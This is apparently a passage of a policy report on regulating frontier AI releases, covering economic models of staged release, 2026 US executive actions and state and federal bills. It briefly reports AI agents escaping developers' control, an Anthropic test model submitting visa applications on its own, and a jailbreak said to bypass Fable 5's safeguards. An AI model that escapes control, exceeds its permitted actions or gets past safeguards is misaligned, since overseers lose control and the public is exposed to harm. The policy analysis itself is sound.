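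Suppose that full adoption brings benefits of 1 in each period and, if the product is harmful, damage of 5. The chance of harm is 20%, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. Expected benefits and damage are then equal, so a planner who could not learn would have no reason to prefer release. If the planner can learn from use and withdraw the product if it proves harmful, the best choice is to release it to everyone at once, as long as the chance of harm is below about 32%. (The January 2024 draft gives this limit with a minus sign where its payoff formula requires a plus. The minus sign would make the limit 46%.) If the first users can never give the product up, the best choice at a 20% chance of harm is to release it to half the population.

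Gans also works out what happens when a laboratory can discover the harm. The table shows how the chance to learn changes the best speed of the first release, compared with no learning. Here, an optimist is someone who expects the benefits to exceed the damage.

| How people learn | Release can be reversed | Release cannot be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, sometimes faster for a pessimist |
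| In a laboratory | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

He thinks laboratory tests work well for physical products and drugs, which behave in much the same way in a test as in use. They work less well when the effect depends on how people respond. A social media algorithm, for example, may look harmless at first and change behavior only after it has spread. Loneliness and dependence on chatbots can develop in the same way, so supporters of staged regulation can reasonably apply this argument to social risks.

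The result also depends on the planner in the model noticing the harm and withdrawing the product. A fast release without monitoring or a power of recall would lose most of the advantage, so people who want no regulator at all cannot rely on the result.

The model also ties learning too closely to adoption. It assumes that a release to 1% of users has a 1% chance of revealing the harm. But for a chatbot with a billion weekly conversations, 1% is ten million, enough to reveal a failure that occurs once in three million conversations, if someone recognizes it. For frequent or easily recognized faults, a small release reveals nearly as much as a large one. Gans (2024) himself, in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, an article for a general audience, recommends more small-scale experiments to find harms while the damage can still be limited.

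### What optimistic developers change

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles directly study small releases, which they call beta tests. Their advice about these tests has changed almost completely since the first version of their paper.

In that version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume that a test on a tiny group reveals a product's full harm to society. The developer decides how novel to make the product, and more novelty means more uncertainty about harm. They find that:

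- Approval after a test is not enough. The regulator can block a bad product, but the developer bears so little of the harm that it still builds products that are too risky.
- A testing requirement alone is not enough either, since the developer may release a product that did badly.
- Unlimited liability gives the best outcome, because the developer then bears all the harm it causes.
- If the developer can lose no more than its revenue, liability alone fails, and the developer sometimes releases too early.
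- Mandatory testing combined with this limited liability comes close to the best outcome. After a bad test, the developer withdraws the product without an order, because liability has made it unprofitable.

With the last combination, society loses only the benefits of safe products during the test, which are small if the test is short. It suits people who want strong courts and required tests but no licensing office. But it depends on a cheap test that finds everything, and on the company and society agreeing about the risks.

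The 2026 version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* assumes instead that developers are more optimistic than society about harm, and that the regulator cannot observe how optimistic each one is. Suppose that a product would earn 50, that society expects damage of 80, and that the developer expects 20. Even with unlimited liability, the developer expects to make 30 and releases the product. A tax on expected harm could correct this only if the regulator knew what the developer believed, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less tax.

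In this version of the model, testing followed by approval achieves the best possible outcome, and it still works when companies cannot pay large damages. The regulator allows a product's immediate release if uncertainty is low. If uncertainty is high, it limits the product to a certain number of test users, then either approves a full release or orders a withdrawal.

That result favors approval, but it depends on two assumptions. The main 2026 model assumes that the developer has already designed its product, so it doesn't address the earlier worry that approval would not stop companies from building things that are too risky. Guerreiro and colleagues also measure welfare by the regulator's beliefs, which assumes that the regulator is right about the risks. Chilson, who considers the FDA too cautious, would reject that assumption. If the regulator is too fearful, the same procedure will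 block good products. Gans's *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* uses a different model and finds that liability does better than restrictions in advance in many scenarios.

The test in the 2026 model is also a release to real people. It is much closer to Project Glasswing, which Guerreiro and colleagues cite, than to an evaluator's simulated conversations. Supporters of staged regulation could accept most of this approach. In the model, however, a regulator cannot use a test release when the release cannot be reversed, and has to allow or forbid the product based on what it already believes.

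An extension covers harms that users do to themselves without realizing it. People normally pay less for a product they expect to hurt them, which gives its maker some reason to be careful. If they don't expect the harm, the maker loses that reason, and companies release even more than they should. The extension fits companion chatbots well, since people in experiments preferred the model that flattered them.

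### Approval, withdrawal and liability together

A legislature can also combine these tools. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, model a company that pays for tests before release, while further evidence arrives for free once the product is on sale. Without regulation, the company would launch immediately and never withdraw. The best combination of tools depends on how much of a good product's public benefit the company cannot turn into revenue:

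1. If the company captures all the benefit, full liability is enough. The company then gains and loses exactly what society does.
2. If it misses a moderate share, the regulator should set standards for approval and withdrawal, and courts should add partial liability. The liability discourages companies from spending too much on testing unpromising products.
3. If it misses a large share, the legislature should remove liability and the regulator should be lenient. Otherwise companies would abandon promising products too early.

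Henry and colleagues use this to explain why American law relies mainly on lawsuits for ordinary products and on clinical trials for drugs. A companion app that benefits only its paying users would belong with ordinary products, which supports the case for courts over an agency. A model that finds flaws in software protects millions of people who never pay for it, so lenient approval and protection from lawsuits would seem justified.

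The second conclusion is unsafe to rely on because the model assumes that a product does no more harm once the company withdraws it, which is false for copied weights or an engineered virus. The model includes the part of L in the simple rule that builds up before withdrawal but omits the part that continues afterwards, so it is a better guide to ordinary chatbots than to catastrophic risks.

Staged regulation also relies on the regulator's freedom to reopen a decision when new evidence arrives, but that freedom is not always an advantage. In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024) study activities that are costly to undo and whose effects become known only after they begin. They identify conditions in which a regulator should commit in advance not to reconsider.

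### Who will look for the harm

Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, ask whether the company or the regulator should produce the evidence that all these rules use. In their model, a company can investigate harms before launch, but only with resources that it would otherwise spend on making the product succeed. The regulator can investigate only after launch. The job should mostly go to whichever can do it at lower cost, and they think that is usually the company for digital platforms.

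If a regulator's powers are set to produce the best decisions after launch, the company has no reason to investigate whether its product is harmful. When the expected harm is modest, the regulator allows a product whose harm is unknown, so a company that reveals a harm would only be fined. When the expected harm is large, the regulator bans a product whose harm is unknown, but the company still gains nothing by investigating, because the fine for a known harm would take all the profit.

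A legislature can restore the incentive by accepting some worse decisions later. It could let the regulator ban a product without proof even when the expected harm is small, or it could limit fines when the expected harm is large, so that a company that discloses a harm keeps some profit. The first option supports Carpenter and Ezell's argument that a power to refuse products gets information from companies. It also counts against relying on lawsuits alone, since a company that must pay only for proven harm may prefer not to know about it.

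Figueroa and colleagues mainly have in mind products that are hard to change once a fault is discovered, such as asbestos or tobacco. A chatbot company can often fix the faults it finds, which gives it a commercial reason to look for them that their model doesn't include. That reason is strong when a fault drives users away but weak when it keeps them talking to the chatbot.

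## How the US executive has reviewed and blocked releases

No federal statute gives an agency a general power to approve or recall AI models. A president who wants to review them before release has to persuade companies to cooperate or use a power Congress granted for another purpose. The Trump administration did both in June 2026. It ordered a voluntary review system for frontier models on June 2, and on June 12 it used export controls in a way that took Claude Fable 5 offline worldwide.

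### Reports and voluntary tests

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, used the Defense Production Act to require reports from developers training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold Anthropic later proposed. Developers had to tell the government about the training and the results of their safety tests, but they could still release a model that had done badly on those tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

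Government testing continued because companies had agreed to it voluntarily. The Commerce Department had created an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with it the next year. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*), but he also wanted the center to keep evaluating commercial systems.

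In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put speed first. CAISI could now study models from at least five leading developers before release, as long as they kept cooperating.

### Executive Order 14409, provision by provision

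Executive Order 14409 was much milder than the drug-style proof of safety that Kevin Hassett had discussed in May. Trump canceled a signing event planned for May 21 because he disliked the text, and told reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead, according to Newsday. He signed a revised version on June 2 without a ceremony. The order asks for a month of early access to advanced models, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported.

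The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out this process:

1. Within 60 days, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified test of what AI models can do in cyberattack and defense.
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, determines how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
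3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. The government must protect the developer's trade secrets.
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order sets no length for the partners' stage, so the public could wait much longer than a month. It also sets no consequence for a bad result, so a developer could release a model on schedule even if officials found that it could break into most banks.

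Under section 3(c), the review provisions cannot be read to authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But that limit applies only to section 3 of the order, and section 5 preserves every department's existing legal powers. Under section 5, the order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a company that felt forced into the review could not sue under section 3(c).

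The order also addressed the shortage of repairs that Project Glasswing exposed. It gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse, voluntary for companies, to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. It directed CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate.

### A finished framework that nobody outside can read

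The administration finished its framework by the August 1 deadline and planned to brief companies on August 4, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. It had no plans to publish it, as Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported for Fortune that evening. On September 9 a group of advocates asked the president to release the document, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). (ARI is Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group.)

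Keeping the test itself secret makes sense, because a published list of attack tasks would show adversaries what the NSA worries about, and developers could train their models to do badly on it. Those reasons don't apply to the procedure. Without the document, a start-up that missed the briefing has to decide whether to volunteer without knowing how long a review usually takes, who will see its model or what happens if officials dislike the result.

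### Three days of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total over the preceding weeks helping the company attack the model's safeguards. A person close to the company, cited in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, said the government had also approved the release.

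Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. The letter required the company, "until further notice", to get an individually validated license before exporting or transferring Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any country or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to the text in Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in California.

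Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night, although Lutnick had not told it to cut off Americans. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained. Its other models stayed available. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, this was the first government intervention to lead to the suspension of general access to a model.

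Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, but the company thought officials believed they had learned of a jailbreak. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon had taken concerns about safety at Anthropic to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and also develops competing models, so it could benefit from either Anthropic's success or its setbacks.

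The two published accounts of the jailbreak differ greatly on how serious it was. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), summarizes press reports that a US company had warned senior officials about a way around the safeguards, said to open up unrestricted cyber abilities such as finding unknown flaws and writing working attacks on them. Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow method, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass.

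Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to withdraw a model, no company could release one, because every safeguard in the industry has such gaps. The argument is strong if Anthropic's description is accurate. But only Fable 5's safeguards keep the abilities of Mythos 5 from the public, so an official who saw one gap could reasonably have feared a wider one. The Cato Institute complained that the government had not published its evidence. The government could have settled the matter by doing so, or by showing the evidence to an independent expert who could report on it.

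### The return

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic's representatives met US officials by video. In a second letter on June 26, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick noted "significant progress" and lifted the license requirement on Mythos 5 for named organizations. Anthropic described them as American organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. According to Mayer Brown, the exemption also covered the foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. Fable 5 stayed offline.

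The government was judging who would use the models, so the product with the stricter safeguards came back second. Judging users makes sense for a security agency, but a consumer regulator would look mainly at the product because it cannot vet hundreds of millions of users.

On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. He cited an evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by them, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion means the technology reaching users it should not, such as a foreign military. Users worldwide began regaining access to Fable 5 on July 1, nearly three weeks after losing it.

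The word "now" suggests that something had changed since June 12. The June 26 letter recorded one promise from Anthropic, to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, but gave no details. A promise about future releases is unusual in an export case. It could mean that Anthropic will share test results, or that it will wait for officials' consent before each launch.

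Bove (2026) called the result a fragile truce in Fortune's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The two sides had already clashed in February, when the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not supply a model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Nobody has shown that this dispute influenced the June order, but an agency invites that suspicion when it gives few reasons for its decisions.

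### Whether using a chatbot is an export

Lutnick's letter used an unusual tool, the "is informed" requirement, which lets the Commerce Department privately notify a single company that it needs a license to export something. Just Security notes that Congress gave the department this power for activities that may, for example, help develop weapons of mass destruction.

The letter cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation allows controls when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

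The second ground fits the order badly, because a rule about Russian and Chinese military intelligence does not obviously justify a license requirement for a Canadian accountant. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign military services, but it knows of no precedent for using such grounds to impose a requirement on every foreign person.

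More fundamentally, using a chatbot may not export anything. A person in Toronto who types a question to Fable 5 receives an answer, but not the model's weights or source code. The Commerce Department said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress has also been considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which implies that current law does not cover it.

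*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, considers the government's best reply, which is that access may leak part of the technology through distillation. A foreign laboratory can send a model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers. The essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Under export rules, showing a foreigner in the United States a program's object code, the form a computer runs, does not count as exporting its source code, even though a patient engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the object code.

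The comparison is sound as a reading of the rules, but in practice the government has a stronger case than the essay allows. Anthropic itself has complained to Washington that foreign laboratories extracted its models' abilities through chat access. That complaint will make it awkward for the company to argue that access transfers no technology.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that the order exceeded the Commerce Department's powers. The department withdrew the controls a week later, which removed most of the reason for a quick ruling. Plaintiffs could still make the same argument if the department restricts another model.

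### A license in form, a recall in effect

The license requirement in Lutnick's letter worked as a ban until officials changed their minds. An individually validated license suits a shipment of machine tools to one buyer, but it was never a realistic way to keep a consumer chatbot running because Anthropic could not have applied separately for each of its foreign users.

The executive used an improvised emergency power that had some features of both a license and a recall but lacked the procedural protections of either. Anthropic described it as "recalling" a commercial model, and the public experienced it that way. When regulators recall a car, they name the defect, so the maker knows what to fix. Here, officials named a risk of misuse by foreign militaries and left the company to work out what would satisfy them.

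| | What Anthropic got |
|---|---|
| Notice | None; the letter took effect on arrival |
| Written reasons | A general risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence |
| Published standard for return | None |
| Time to a decision | 14 days for Mythos 5's named users, 18 days for everyone |
| Way to contest it | Talks with officials; a customer also sued |

The speed deserves some credit, since eighteen days is less than the 30-day review in the executive order. But Anthropic could get cabinet officials on a call, and a small company with the same letter might have waited months.

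A court challenge would have been hard too. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most such decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies usually use to challenge federal agencies. A company can still argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but not merely that the decision was unreasonable. Mark and Scher's four safeguards for rules that restrict speech in advance include clear standards and a burden on the government to justify a refusal, and the June order offered neither.

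Other parts of the government had little chance to catch a mistake. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026). The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter sent to Lutnick six days after the order, raised questions about what this new use of export law would mean for other AI companies. Bills before Congress would create a statutory power to block models and set rules for using it.

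The government's tests before launch did not protect Anthropic. A formal approval that officials could reverse only with new evidence would have given the company grounds to object. Approval on those terms would have benefited Anthropic, although opponents of approval usually see it as a burden on companies.

### A delay by request

OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.6 during the same weeks. On June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter, it announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing the model first to a small group of trusted partners, and that it had told the government who they were. It called this a "short-term step" and the best route to wider availability within weeks, while it worked with the government on a repeatable process for later releases.

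The White House framework did not yet exist, but the rollout closely resembled the one in Executive Order 14409. The government got a preview first, followed by trusted partners and then the public. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) covers both the request and the return of Fable 5.

OpenAI was formally free to refuse, but it had just seen a competitor lose its best product on a Friday evening, and any sensible executive would have considered that. Because OpenAI agreed, there was no order to challenge in court and no published finding. Ball's complaint that the voluntary program had become an involuntary approval regime fits this episode better than the Fable 5 case, in which the government openly used a legal power.

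The delay probably did little harm. People still had the previous ChatGPT models, and the partners could use the time to look for flaws in their systems. By August a version of GPT-5.6 was answering everyday chats. It is harder to judge what the government would have done if it had disliked what it saw in the preview. The order gives it no power to stop a release, so it would presumably have asked for more time, and then perhaps sent another letter.

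### A testing center that stopped publishing

Executive Order 14409 involves the Commerce Department only through the director of its standards institute, and it never mentions CAISI. In June, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarized Wall Street Journal reporting that some officials thought the order gave CAISI's work to a new group. CAISI would keep testing models internally, but it was no longer clear that it could share the results with the public.

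By November the office had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the Associated Press found it weaker. In the report, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. The center had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its findings. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

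The center's results were the only part of federal testing that the public could check. Parents, hospitals and members of Congress can't base decisions on a report that only the White House sees. Some people told the Associated Press that closer ties to the president could bring the center more attention and money. They may be right, and $10 million is very little for an office that is supposed to examine the most capable models in the world.

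### Self-policing with deadlines

After the summer's reports of AI agents escaping their developers' control, Trump signed an accord on September 29 with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The companies promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor to check whether the controls work, and a committee of each board to review the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord said it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

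Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these steps, or had promised to. The day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns without being ordered to. That counts in favor of self-policing, though a pledge matters most when a company does not want to halt a release.

Trump assigned the follow-up to a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It first told companies to report rogue behavior by their products and correct it immediately, according to Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. An Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned that late reports and inadequate corrections would "not be tolerated", but they discussed no new laws or rules at their first formal meeting, on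 October 15, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The task force has until mid-February 2027, the end of its 120 days, to settle how the government should handle AI.

On December 3 the task force and the six companies put dates on the accord. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By December 31, 2026, each company forms an internal team to monitor model safety, hires an external auditor, and announces a timeline for technical safety controls.
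- By January 31, 2027, it has minimum internal standards for those controls, and aims to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

The deadlines improve on a pledge with no dates, but Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes that the accord is still nonbinding. The companies will hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards that the auditors would presumably check. There is no deadline for finishing an audit. Each company also hires its own auditor, which keeps the conflict of interest that the Future of Life Institute's draft was designed to remove. Most importantly, companies don't have to wait for an audit before releasing a model. A company could hire an auditor on December 31 and release a new model on January 2 without breaking any of its promises.

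### Powers built for national security

All of these measures treat AI as a security problem. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes Executive Order 14409 as presenting AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. A model becomes "covered" only through its cyber abilities, so a companion chatbot that encouraged depressed users to give up would not qualify. The Fable 5 letter concerned foreign military intelligence.

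The SI Force has a slightly wider remit. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The last area might include chatbots that manipulate their users, but the incidents that prompted the task force's work involved agents getting into computer systems.

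These legal tools would be hard to adapt to consumer chatbots. The Commerce Department could not have used its June letter to withdraw OpenAI's sycophantic April 2025 update from American teenagers, because providing a chatbot to Americans in the United States is not an export. A president could ask the six companies that signed the accord to add mental health to their auditors' work, and they might well agree. But the request would not cover the products that worry Bernstein most, because Character.AI and most other makers of companion apps have not signed.

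## Laws and bills on testing the most capable models

Companies face no fine for breaking their promises to the White House, and the June executive order lets developers decide whether to submit a model for review. Three states have gone further and passed laws, and members of Congress have proposed at least six federal plans since June 2026. The plans differ in which models they cover, who tests them and when, who sees the results, and whether anyone can stop a release.

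### What three states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers test their own models. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that by the time they release a new or modified model, they must publish a report on its abilities, intended uses and restrictions, and the results of their catastrophic risk assessments. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework describing how they manage such risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

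A company can publish alarming test results, release the model anyway, and still comply with SB 53. A large developer has to follow its own framework, so a promise in it to hold back certain models would be binding. But the company writes that promise and can later change it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers above the same revenue threshold to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three laws center on transparency,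 safety frameworks and incident reports. None of them requires official approval before a release.

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have been stricter. It required yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down, and it prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Even so, developers would not have needed official approval before releasing a model. They would have judged the risk themselves, and the attorney general could have sued if they misjudged it.

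### From the Great American AI Act to FRONTIER

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Its requirements resembled those in the state laws. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They would also have to publish safety reports before releasing new models, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

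The main addition was a new kind of private auditor, the independent verification organization. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CAISI would license these organizations and that large developers would have to hire one.

In return, the draft would have overridden for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, including the frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois. It would not have affected laws on the use or deployment of models. A state that required a certificate before release could have argued that its rule still applied, but developers would have replied that testing a model is part of developing it.

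The sponsors turned the core of the draft into the FRONTIER Act and introduced it on July 23 as H.R. 9925. It covers the same 10²⁶ operations as SB 53, and the text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers by size:

- Every frontier developer publishes a report on a new or substantially modified model before or at release, and tells the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
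- A large developer has earned more than $50 million over the past three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It also needs a framework that meets federal minimum requirements, a yearly independent audit, and a summary of the risks from its own internal use of models, normally every three months.
- A very large developer has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It also has to hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months.

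Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best* explains that the auditor checks whether a company follows its framework, while the verifier judges whether the company's safety practices are adequate. If a framework promises one week of testing for cyberattack skills, the auditor confirms that the testing lasted a week, and the verifier judges whether a week is enough.

The July bill defines "enough" risk reduction oddly. The developer must reduce catastrophic risk until the model's anticipated benefits outweigh the remaining risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. A model expected to bring $20 billion in benefits would pass even with a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, because the expected loss is $10 billion. A verifier could reasonably refuse to weigh a possible catastrophe this way, but the definition gives it little support.

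A verifier that finds a serious weakness cannot hold up a release. It recommends corrections, and the company has 14 days to describe what it will do about them. The verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on the response. Within 30 days of getting the report, the company sends the key findings and that opinion to the Commerce Department. The company must also publish a redacted version of the report. Verifiers have a strong reason to be careful, since the department must revoke a verifier's license if models it has verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had pointed out the problem and the company ignored it.

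The companies' duty to hire a verifier begins within a year after the department first licenses one that can take on a client. If no suitable organization applies, the duty never starts. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so this condition could easily delay the most demanding part of the bill.

### A power to stop a model

Under the July bill, the Commerce Secretary may suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary can do this before or after the model is released. An order can apply to everyone, or only to certain users, purposes or ways of accessing the model.

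Each of these orders must describe the conduct that creates the danger, any correction that would remove it, and the criteria for lifting the order. A final order must also include a written finding with its factual basis. The letter that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June gave Anthropic none of this.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. Under a literal reading, the Secretary would only have to show that the risk exists now, even if the disaster might be years away, which is a lower bar than the ordinary meaning of "imminent". A court could well insist on the ordinary meaning, but Congress should not rely on that in a law that can shut down a company's main product.

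FRONTIER lets the government stop a release but does not require a government test before each launch, so using that power also depends on someone checking in time. The public report may appear on launch day, and a verifier's last review may be almost six months old. The department can order an extra assessment of a very large developer at any time, even just to check earlier findings, but it does not have to.

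The bill does not cover most harms to chatbot users. It defines a catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident involving weapons, certain crimes committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. A chatbot that encouraged 60 suicides in 60 separate conversations would not meet that definition.

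By December, Trahan had revised FRONTIER. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the new version still relies on private verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards. The bill no longer overrides stronger state laws. The July version had already limited preemption to three specific functions, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong.

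### The Senate's negotiations and Cantwell's principles

In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a bill that would let the federal government block the release of models judged unsafe, though companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The talks involved John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarizing Reuters reporting). The bill would also impose a duty of care on developers, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. It would cover only the most advanced models and would override state AI laws.

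The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would get or who would run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test models. Cruz later spoke of "independent judges". In a September 16 letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition urged the Senate to require independent evaluation before companies use models internally and before they release them. The coalition also asked for binding government standards and for states to keep the right to go further.

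*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce a bill the following week. A month later, Thune was still working on one.

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not part of those talks. On October 7 she published her own six principles, which would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set safety standards and have the government and outside groups test models continuously. An aide suggested that government experts might test whether models help with biological or nuclear weapons, while outside testers might check whether agents deceive their operators, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Developers would have to disclose risks publicly and report incidents.

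The principles don't specify how they would be enforced. The aide mentioned civil or criminal penalties but no power to refuse a release. Still, Cantwell's position had changed considerably in a few months. Earlier in 2026, she had co-sponsored a bill for voluntary testing standards.

### Approval under MONITOR and standards under SAFE

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, Targeted News Service reported. It is the only current federal plan that clearly requires approval before release. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime in which a new Commerce Department regulator oversees evaluations, independent verification organizations carry them out, and developers may not release an advanced model without approval.

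FRONTIER allows a model to be sold unless the Secretary makes a finding against it, whereas MONITOR keeps it off the market until it is approved. An understaffed agency would therefore miss dangers under FRONTIER and delay products under MONITOR. American courts would also scrutinize MONITOR more closely, because they might treat it as a prior restraint on speech.

Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. The limited first release of GPT-5.6 showed that they have a point in practice, but the legal difference is large because OpenAI could have refused.

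MONITOR is not the first federal bill of its kind. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that developers above a computing threshold submit their models to an Energy Department testing program before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. That bill made participation in the program a condition of release, which is a lighter requirement than approval.

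The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities, or require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research.

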